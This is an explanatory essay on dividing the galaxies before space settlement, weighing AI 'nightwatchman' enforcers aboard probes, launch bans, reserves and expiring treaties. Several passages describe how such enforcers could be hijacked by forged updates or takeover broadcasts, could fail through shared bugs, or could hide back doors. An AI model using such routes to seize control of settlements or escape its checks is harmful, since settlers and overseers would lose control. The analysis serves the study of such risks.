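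If a cell's machinery is less accurate than a critical level, each generation makes more errors than the last until the cell stops working. Above that level, the error rate settles at a low value. Cells normally operate above it, and engineers would have to make sure that a probe's factories did too.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) estimates that probes exploring a galaxy would copy themselves about 100 billion times, roughly once per star. It considers this modest, given how much data computers already copy every second with hardly any uncorrected errors, and how many times cells divide without causing cancer. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) objects that a probe is not comparable to a single cell, since it would have many cell-like parts and complex software.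 But it agrees that the risk of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building such probes.

The code should be easier to preserve than the hardware. A new probe could compare its copy with a 256-bit digital fingerprint of the original, and a random error would go unnoticed only about once in 10<sup>77</sup> cases. The first failure seems much more likely to come from a badly written rule, or from settlers who find a way round a good one, although nobody can calculate similar odds for these.

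### Changing the rules after departure

Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or a physicist discovered a new way to destroy the universe, an update would go out to every star system. Nightwatchmen in a galaxy 100 million light-years away would enforce the old code for another 100 million years, so different places would always be under different versions of the code.

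Cosmic expansion would eventually put some places beyond the reach of updates. Consulting the settlers would be even harder, because in most of a territory settled at half light speed, they could never send Earth a report and get an answer. Forethought expects people to discover the main physical dangers before they leave the solar system, in which case safety updates would rarely be necessary. People would find it harder to finish revising their moral views before they leave.

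Updates also give an attacker a way in. In *Our Next Billion Years*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes Hans Moravec's idea that a civilisation could expand almost at light speed by broadcasting a message that tricks others into building a machine that takes them over. Colonies with nightwatchmen would already contain a machine stronger than they were that acted on messages from far away. Anyone who could forge an update, or take over the authority that issues them, might gain control of every colony in range.

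The nightwatchmen might eventually switch themselves off. Once settlers have occupied every reachable star system and the galaxies have drifted out of contact, vacuum decay in one galaxy could no longer harm the others. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But switching off would leave nobody to prevent suffering. It would also be risky in the Local Group and galaxy clusters, whose galaxies never drift out of contact.

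### A shared flaw

If every nightwatchman is identical, a single bug could affect them all, and each would be powerful enough to do what it liked with its colony. Forethought suggests using several very different designs that enforce the same rules, but admits that more designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, the chance that the probes fail in every galaxy is 1%. With ten designs, each covering a tenth of the galaxies, the chance that all ten fail is only 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 9.6%. Using several designs therefore protects well against failures that stay local, but increases the risk if a single failure can destroy everything.

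Putting two designs on the same probe might avoid this trade-off. If either could block a forbidden act, a violation would require both to fail. If their failures were independent, each design could fail in as many as 7 galaxies in 10 million and the pair would still meet the 1% target. But they might not be independent, since engineers would probably build both from the same science and with the help of similar AIs. The two designs could also disagree about harmless projects, or fight each other.

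### Surveillance and bad rules

A nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to blind it. Forethought thinks this might mean monitoring every large industrial facility in each star system, and accepts that some people would find such a future less free and less valuable. It proposes strict monitoring only for dangers serious enough to require it, such as attempts to trigger vacuum decay, and would tolerate missing a few tax evaders.

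The essay also expresses hope for "structured transparency", meaning ways to check for one thing without learning anything else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* earlier proposed a similar AI for Earth. In the online discussion of that proposal, one reader notes that an AI inspector's memory, unlike a human's, can be wiped after it files its report. Another replies that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to search for only one thing, because the power to search is tempting to use for other purposes. A settler light-years from any other authority would have nobody to complain to about such misuse.

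Writing a short code is also hard. A reader in the same discussion asks whether trespassing or squatting would count as violence under a rule against starting it. A rule against seizing other people's galaxies would raise similar questions, such as whether settlers could build in the empty space between two claims. The code could prevent moral progress if it is too broad or too hard to change, but people will get round it if it is too narrow and rewrite it if it is too easy to change.

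Even a precise rule could be unjust. A nightwatchman whose code protected property would enforce the lasting inequality that *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to, against people who might have no other way to challenge it.

One reader who replied to Forethought's essay suggested looking for loopholes in the rules before anyone leaves the solar system. People would increase their resources about tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat the process several times. This would probably expose many of the loopholes, but not those that appear only when settlers have been out of contact for a million years.

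Forethought supports the idea conditionally and would probably oppose it if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Developers cannot give such a guarantee even for today's much simpler systems. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, might help one day, but it cannot prove that the specification matches what people want.

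### Simpler limits

A probe could instead carry a list of the stars in its owner's claim and be unable to build anywhere else. No superintelligence would rule the settlers, and inspectors would have far less to check. But once the settlers had their own industry, they could build new probes without the list.

That weakness might not matter if the first probes flew straight from the solar system to every reachable galaxy, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario. If they flew at the highest practical speed, later probes could not overtake them, so each galaxy's owner would get there first and could then defend it. The simple list might be enough to protect property, but it would not prevent vacuum decay or cruelty.

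Another option is to limit how many times a probe can copy itself. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, takes the idea from human cells, which can divide only about 50 times because the caps on their chromosomes get shorter with each division. A limit of 37 doublings would allow about one probe for each of 100 billion stars, and a limit of ten would be enough for a claim to a thousand stars. The limit would not control where the copies went. Ellery also finds that it can fail as it does in cancer, where cells rebuild the caps and keep multiplying.

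On the Moon, engineers could stop runaway machines by withholding supplies, but Ellery notes that this would fail for interstellar probes, which gather their own materials. Error correction would still work, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends combining it with a limit on the number of generations. *To evolve or not to evolve* adds stricter measures, such as preventing machines from learning or messaging each other. Machines restricted this way would be more predictable, but they could not pass on rule changes.

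Tegmark describes a probe that would depend on its senders for longer. It would land with little more than the ability to build a large antenna, then wait for detailed instructions from home. If it accepted only instructions approved by all the parties, they could still stop a settlement after launch by sending none. But their control would end once the instructions had arrived and the settlers had industry of their own.

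### Checking a rival's probe

Each party would need to know what was on the other's probes before launch, since a recall message might take a century or more to catch up. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the major powers first agree on a written list of duties for its AI on Earth. They would then make the AI's training transparent enough for each power to see that the developers had used that list and added no back door.

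If that required too much trust, the United States and China could each build an enforcer to watch the other's territory. Applied to probes, this could mean that each one carries an American and a Chinese nightwatchman. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* leaves open how the two would settle a disagreement, and in another galaxy they could not refer it to anyone else.

Spot checks would be a poor substitute for inspecting every probe. If one of 1,000 probes had no nightwatchman, inspectors who took apart 100 at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. The parties would do better to assemble every probe jointly and guard it until launch.

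Enforcing the division would also require finding secret launchers. The difficulty depends on the weight of the payload, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at anywhere from 30 grams to 500 tons. At half light speed, a 30-gram probe has as much kinetic energy as a large power station produces in about five days, and a 500-ton probe has as much as the whole world now uses in more than ten years. A real launch would need more energy than this in both cases, because of losses and the fuel for braking. Even so, a country might be able to hide the launch of a 30-gram probe, but it could hardly hide the launch of a 500-ton one.

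### If one party launches without the rules

Nightwatchmen have to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race. Forethought warns that settlers who left earlier might outrun or overpower nightwatchmen sent later.

The other parties could try to stop the launch by force. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that it would cost a leading country about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up space-based interceptors to attack rockets leaving today's launch sites, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. Milder methods, such as occupying the best orbits and lunar sites, would raise a rival's costs by only 5–7%. Interceptors aimed at Earth could not stop a launch from elsewhere in the solar system. They would also be no help if their owner was the one breaking the agreement.

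The Earth-based enforcer in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would block launches for everyone. It would also refuse to recognise early claims to large parts of the universe, because today's governments cannot speak for future people and do not know what they are giving away. One reader points out that once an enforcer has banned war, the outcome of any negotiation depends on what each side gets if the talks fail, and nobody has an obvious default share of space. Dividing space in advance would give each side a default share, if the enforcer accepted the division.

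Speed limits would make cheating more rewarding. If lawful probes could fly at only 80% of light speed, a rogue probe at 99% could leave 200 million years after them and still be first to a galaxy a billion light-years away. The parties could agree that an unlawful launch would suspend the limits and cancel the violator's claims. They could send faster probes, with nightwatchmen on board, to the galaxies the violator was heading for. This response could start within days of the offence, unlike a punishment between galaxies. But it would work only if the other parties could fly faster than the violator, so a party that secretly launched at the highest practical speed could keep its lead.

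## The risk of fixing the future too early

If every probe carries its own enforcer, a badly drawn division could last as long as a good one. That is the main reason to leave the galaxies undivided for now, and the case for doing so rests on four premises:

- The people able to sign now are few, and they do not represent everyone whom the division would affect.
- They know too little about morality and the universe to choose well.
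- Their choice would be hard to reverse.
- Waiting costs very little.

### Who would sign, and what they would know

People not yet born cannot join the talks, and most people alive today would be left out too. According to the essay that drew the comparison with Tordesillas, the terms would probably emerge at a few moments when power changes hands or powerful groups settle a dispute in writing. Examples are an international convention on AI, a government takeover of AI companies, or a decision by those companies to hand control to their own AI systems. The people deciding would be short of time, confused, and mostly worried about their rivals.

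The same essay suggests that outsiders start drafting principles now, because hurried negotiators borrow text. The first Geneva Convention grew out of a Swiss businessman's book about the aftermath of a battle, and the drafters of the US Constitution borrowed from John Locke. Published drafts would give negotiators better ideas to choose from, but they would not make the signatories more representative. The people now writing about dividing galaxies are also a tiny and unusual group.

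A division made today could also turn present-day chance events into permanent differences. In *If the stars were given out today*, people receive stars in proportion to their current wealth. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, each dollar would entitle its owner to about 4 million stars, so someone who had lost $20 the day before would receive 80 million fewer.

Moral views have changed a lot in a short time. In 1800, slavery was legal in the British, Spanish, Portuguese and Ottoman empires. If those governments had signed an agreement about galaxies, it would probably have let owners take slaves with them. Nobody knows which present practices will look as bad in two centuries, though the treatment of animals and the treatment of digital minds are obvious candidates.

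Good advice might arrive much sooner than that. Astral Codex Ten describes superintelligences solving whichever philosophical problems are solvable before they help governments plan settlement. One reader of the AI 2040 scenario asked why its delegates negotiate a treaty before their AI advisers have worked out what an ideal civilisation among the galaxies would look like. One of its authors agreed in principle, but said that AIs this skilled at philosophy may be very hard to build and may not appear by default. If they do appear, signing a treaty a few years earlier would mean giving up a great deal of knowledge to save little time.

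### Whether a division could be undone

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition on which an event locks in some feature of the future if many outcomes were possible before it and far fewer have a serious chance afterwards. Nothing has to last forever. Dividing the galaxies in advance could therefore lock in the future even if owners later traded or gave away star systems, because the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

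The starting shares could last if galaxies are easier to defend than to attack, and AI-run institutions like those described in *AGI and lock-in* could preserve the rules. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in how valuable the future turns out to be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

*On Owning Galaxies* predicts that superintelligence will end property rights. If it does, an early division would do less lasting harm, but it would also fail to prevent a race.

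Signing the treaty is much easier to reverse than launching probes, because the parties can still amend it until the first launch. But even before then, changes that take galaxies from someone will be hard to agree on, since each holder can refuse to give up its claim. A party that discovered in 2060 that its share was twice as valuable as expected would have little reason to renegotiate.

### What a thousand years would cost

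A thousand-year wait would lose about 3,000 galaxies, roughly one part in 5 million of the reachable total. A one-in-1,000 chance that the wait improves the use of the remaining galaxies by 0.02% would be enough to make up for that loss. Almost anyone who thinks people can learn from experience should agree that the wait is worthwhile.

The larger drawback of waiting is the risk that somebody launches in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about agreements to slow down AI. It notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the American and Russian limits on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026. If an agreement not to launch had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of collapse could be no more than about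 1 in 9,500.

If a collapse would destroy a tenth of the value of the future, a 1% yearly risk of collapse reduces the future's expected value by one part in 1,000 each year. That is about 5 million times the yearly loss from cosmic expansion.

A long wait therefore does little harm only if something reliably prevents launches. Astral Codex Ten argues that once trustworthy AIs control the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, people could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs needed that long to be sure it was safe. The same reasoning would apply to launches. Until AIs have that control, each extra year of reflection carries a political risk. The parties also learn more about which of them is likely to win, which makes it harder to agree on an equal split.

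### What happens if nobody decides

The main reply to the case for waiting is that having no agreement also fixes the future. MacAskill argues that if star systems go to whoever reaches them first, the groups with the most power when settlement begins could keep it indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled procedure could avoid both results but might rest on mistaken principles.

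This reply is a convincing argument against doing nothing, but governments could also forbid launches without allocating any galaxies. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws and treaties that would require international agreement before anyone could travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Another version would permit only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. He thinks an advocate might meet little resistance to such a clause, since so few people expect it to matter. A shorter version of the essay, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, also recommends promoting a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which "seizers keepers" grabs are clearly illegal.

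A bare ban leaves each party guessing what it will get when the ban ends. In the earlier game, a party that expects to receive *s* out of 100 by waiting has no reason to launch against a patient rival if the probability that enforcement works is at least

(90 − *s*) / (100 − *s*).

For a party assured of half, that threshold is 80%. A party that fears it will end up with only 10 will wait only if enforcement is at least 89% reliable. A ban therefore preserves far more choice than a division, but it needs better enforcement whenever one side is pessimistic about future talks.

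### Owners who freeze their own beliefs

Even a fair division could fix the future inside each share. MacAskill expects people to gain much more control over their own beliefs and preferences, most clearly if they exist as software. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of a creed, so that no evidence could ever change their mind. A political extremist could choose permanent loyalty to a party to prove their devotion. Others might do the same because their community expected it.

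Owners could also design the people who came after them. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once parents and manufacturers can choose what new minds will value.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario argued about how common this would be. One asked what would stop people from telling obedient AIs to "keep me faithful" to some creed to demonstrate their virtue, a point that another commenter credits to the writer Wei Dai. A defender of the plan replied that few people would be both orthodox enough to want this and strategic enough to arrange it before AI changed everything. The first commenter answered that it takes no strategy, because with billions of believers, someone is bound to try it as soon as an AI can do it well.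 The commenter added that others will then imitate them or compete to look equally devout.

The defender also doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years, and thought that even believers who enforced their faith would create good and beautiful things over a billion years. The first expectation is based on history, in which dogmas changed because believers died and their children misunderstood or rejected what they were taught. An AI that kept people faithful would remove those causes of change.

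A low rate of freezing could also have a large effect if no owner ever reversed the decision. If 1% of the remaining open-minded owners froze their beliefs each century, half would be frozen after about 7,000 years, which is less than a tenth of the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, and 95% after about 30,000 years. It would likely take longer than this, because the rate would probably fall once the owners most attracted to certainty had frozen their beliefs.

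The scenario's universal rights would not stop this. Bans on torture and slavery protect people from treatment they hate, but these settlers might be content. MacAskill points out that a future dictator would not need to watch or threaten citizens designed to approve of the regime. One critic of the AI 2040 plan fears that an autocrat who received a fraction of the universe could rule up to 10<sup>52</sup> people.

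A right to leave has the same weakness, because it helps only those who want to go. It would be more useful with a rule about how owners may create new minds, for example that everyone must be able to understand the alternatives and change their beliefs. The plan's defender suggested a related rule, that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some awareness of what they are giving up. Either rule would need a judge to decide when a believer had understood enough, and many religious parents would see the judge as an enemy of their faith.

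Another answer is to have AIs act on what people would want after much more thought, an idea usually called coherent extrapolated volition. One commenter proposed a modest form, in which an AI warns you whenever you would certainly later wish it had. Others objected that the person you would become after a thousand years of thinking might be so alien that you would not want to be bound by their wishes.

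Under a revised proposal meant to meet this objection, an AI would simulate many ways your thinking might develop and ask what your future selves would do if they were trying to help you as you are now. It would act only where they agreed. This would protect someone who was tempted by a creed, since many of their possible future selves might regret freezing their belief in it. But it would do much less for someone who had already made their faith unshakeable, because every simulation would start from that faith. The AIs would therefore have to apply the test before anyone could freeze their beliefs, and the parties would have to agree on it before launch.

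People who disagree about nearly everything else might still agree to rule out a few outcomes. The essay that drew the comparison with Tordesillas proposes first ruling out immortal sadistic dictators, people being forced to live forever against their will, and a single stagnant culture everywhere, though it accepts that even these may be less obvious choices than they look. Forethought makes a similar argument for its nightwatchmen. It admits that they would lock in a legal code, but argues that this may be close to the least lock-in that can avert catastrophe. MacAskill cautions that committing only to minimal moral norms might lead inexorably to more.

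### Releasing the galaxies in stages

Several proposals try to divide some resources now while leaving most of the future open. The AI Futures Project's idea of releasing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on would let later people use a better rule for the rest. The critic who objected to permanent inequality thinks the great advantage of repeated rounds is that people can correct one round's mistakes before the next.

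A slow timetable could keep some space unavailable for billions of years. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would become available only after 10 billion years. The critic's own plan, which assigns space in shells 1,000 light-years thick, could also take too long. It would need 16.5 million shells to reach the present limit, so at one shell every thousand years it would take longer than the current age of the universe. Doubling the radius each time would take only 24 releases after the first.

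| Schedule | Time until the last release | Galaxies lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% now, after 100 years, after 1,000 years, then every 1,000 years | 8,000 years | 0.00016% |
| 10% now, after 100 years, after 1,000 years, then at tenfold intervals | 10 billion years | most of them |
| Shells 1,000 light-years thick, one every 1,000 years | over 16 billion years on paper | most of them |
| Shells that double the radius every 1,000 years | 24,000 years | 0.0005% |

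Whether the unallocated part restarts the race depends on who protects it. Take the earlier game, in which a party that races alone gets 90 out of 100 and each gets 50 if both wait. Suppose the parties allocate 10 now, five each, and leave the other 90 unprotected. In the same proportions, a party that races alone would take 81 of those 90, instead of the 45 it could expect by waiting. It would gain 36 by racing, compared with 40 if nothing had been allocated, so allocating the first 10 would reduce the gain from racing by only a tenth.

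The parties could threaten to take away a violator's existing share, but the violator would risk only five to gain 36. Even if that punishment were certain, it would deter a launch only once the parties had allocated about 44% of the resources. Until then they would have to protect the unallocated galaxies as strictly as the allocated ones. Nightwatchmen could do this by refusing launches towards any galaxy that nobody yet held.

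Even if the remainder is well guarded, parties could still compete over the next release. In the contest model described earlier, two parties competing for 100 by spending on wealth or weapons each spend 25. If they compete for ten separate portions of 10, each party spends 2.5 per portion, again 25 in total. Dividing in stages therefore doesn't reduce spending if power decides every stage, and the winners of early rounds would enter later ones with more resources. The critic recognises that later rounds would have to adjust for people who had used their holdings to enhance themselves. A rule that nobody can influence, such as equal shares with a census date already in the past, would avoid the contest but give up some of the flexibility.

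Shells also help at the start, because allocating the first one settles who gets the nearest stars and removes the most urgent reason to launch. The parties would still need to allocate the outer shells, or reliably ban launches towards them, before probes reached the highest practical speed, after which nobody could overtake the leader.

If each shell doubles the radius, the outermost one holds seven-eighths of the total volume. Releasing it last keeps the largest decision open for longest, but it also lets a party that expects to dominate in 24,000 years agree to every earlier release and lose very little.

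### Keeping some back for later claimants

Unlike a staged release, a reserve has a purpose. The parties would divide most of the galaxies now and hold some back for future people, for kinds of mind that nobody has yet recognised, or for countries that join late. They could then give a share to anyone the original division left out without taking galaxies from an existing holder.

The size of the reserve limits the mistakes it can correct. If the parties hold back 10% and later conclude that digital minds deserved half of everything, the reserve covers only a fifth of the correction. A 90% reserve would cover all of it, but would give the parties little more than a launch ban does.

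The parties also need a default for the reserve in case they never agree on what to do with it, and that default can give some of them a reason to obstruct. Suppose two holders keep 30% of the galaxies in reserve and will split them equally after a thousand years if nobody else has established a claim. Each holder would gain 15% of the galaxies by rejecting every newcomer. If the reserve stays empty instead, the holders gain nothing by rejecting claims, but a party that has used up its own share may decide to take the unused galaxies. An independent trustee would have neither incentive, provided the holders could not replace it.

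The location of the reserve could also matter. A single block of remote galaxies would be easy to neglect and easy for a determined violator to target. If the parties instead chose reserve star systems by lot within every galaxy, each owner would have some unclaimed space nearby. Dissenters with a right to leave would then have somewhere to go. Neighbours on all sides would also notice a seizure within a few thousand years instead of millions.

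### Agreements that expire

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He gives the use of space resources as an example of a decision we are not yet wise enough to make permanently. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years.

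Jefferson took the figure from mortality tables, which showed that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later. If people no longer aged, the majority that made a law might never die, and his argument would have to rest instead on people changing their minds.

Madison replied that temporary laws would make property insecure. As the end of each term approached, people would fight over whether to renew the existing rights or replace them. A temporary treaty dividing the galaxies could cause the same problem. If everyone became free to launch when it expired, they would spend its last years preparing, and the race would start on the expiry date.

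An expiry date can also do harm if unused claims lapse. The ITU's seven-year limit on unused filings makes sense for scarce orbital positions that others want to use, but a similar rule for galaxies would push holders to launch before their claims ran out. An expiry date could also do little about a claim that someone had already used. After 19 years, a probe travelling at half light speed would be 9.5 light-years away and would have passed only a handful of star systems.

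MacAskill also suggests that terms could end after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. If AIs did a century's worth of thinking every year, a treaty with a 20-year term would stay in force through 2,000 years' worth of thinking. But with a computation limit, a party that wanted new terms could end the old ones sooner by running more computers. A treaty could avoid this by allowing a review when either the time limit or the computation limit is reached, without letting either one end the ban on launches. If the review failed, the old restrictions would stay in force, as the ban on mining in Antarctica would if nobody could agree to lift it.

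Claims granted for a short term may last much longer. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then uses those to secure the next 40. Ten such periods add up to more than 10,000 years. If the government had a 95% chance of securing each period, it would have a 60% chance of securing all ten. The holders of temporary claims could do the same if they controlled renewal, so the treaty would have to give that decision to people who did not benefit from the existing terms.

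### Intelsat's temporary terms

MacAskill's main example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. He argues that other countries were more willing to join because the American-led arrangement was not yet final.

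The interim terms favoured the United States. Its representative, the company Comsat, started with 61% of the ownership and votes and was sure to keep a majority however many countries joined. Under the permanent agreements, each member's investment depended on how much it used the network, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. By the 1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter. The interim terms stayed in force until the permanent agreements replaced them, so the network still had rules during the three years after the original target of 1970.

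The United States had practical reasons to accept a smaller role. An international telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so the network was worth little without other countries. The satellites also wore out quickly. The first, Early Bird, had a design life of 18 months, and every replacement gave the members another chance to change who paid and who decided. A settler in another galaxy would not depend on anyone else's equipment, and could keep building for billions of years with material already there.

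Interim terms could work better for things that wear out or stay within reach, such as launch sites, inspection rights and shares of the Sun's energy, than for other galaxies. A five-year agreement on who may build solar collectors near Mercury would leave something to renegotiate when it expired, as long as it limited how much each party could build. A five-year permit to send probes to other galaxies would not, because probes already launched would keep going after it expired.
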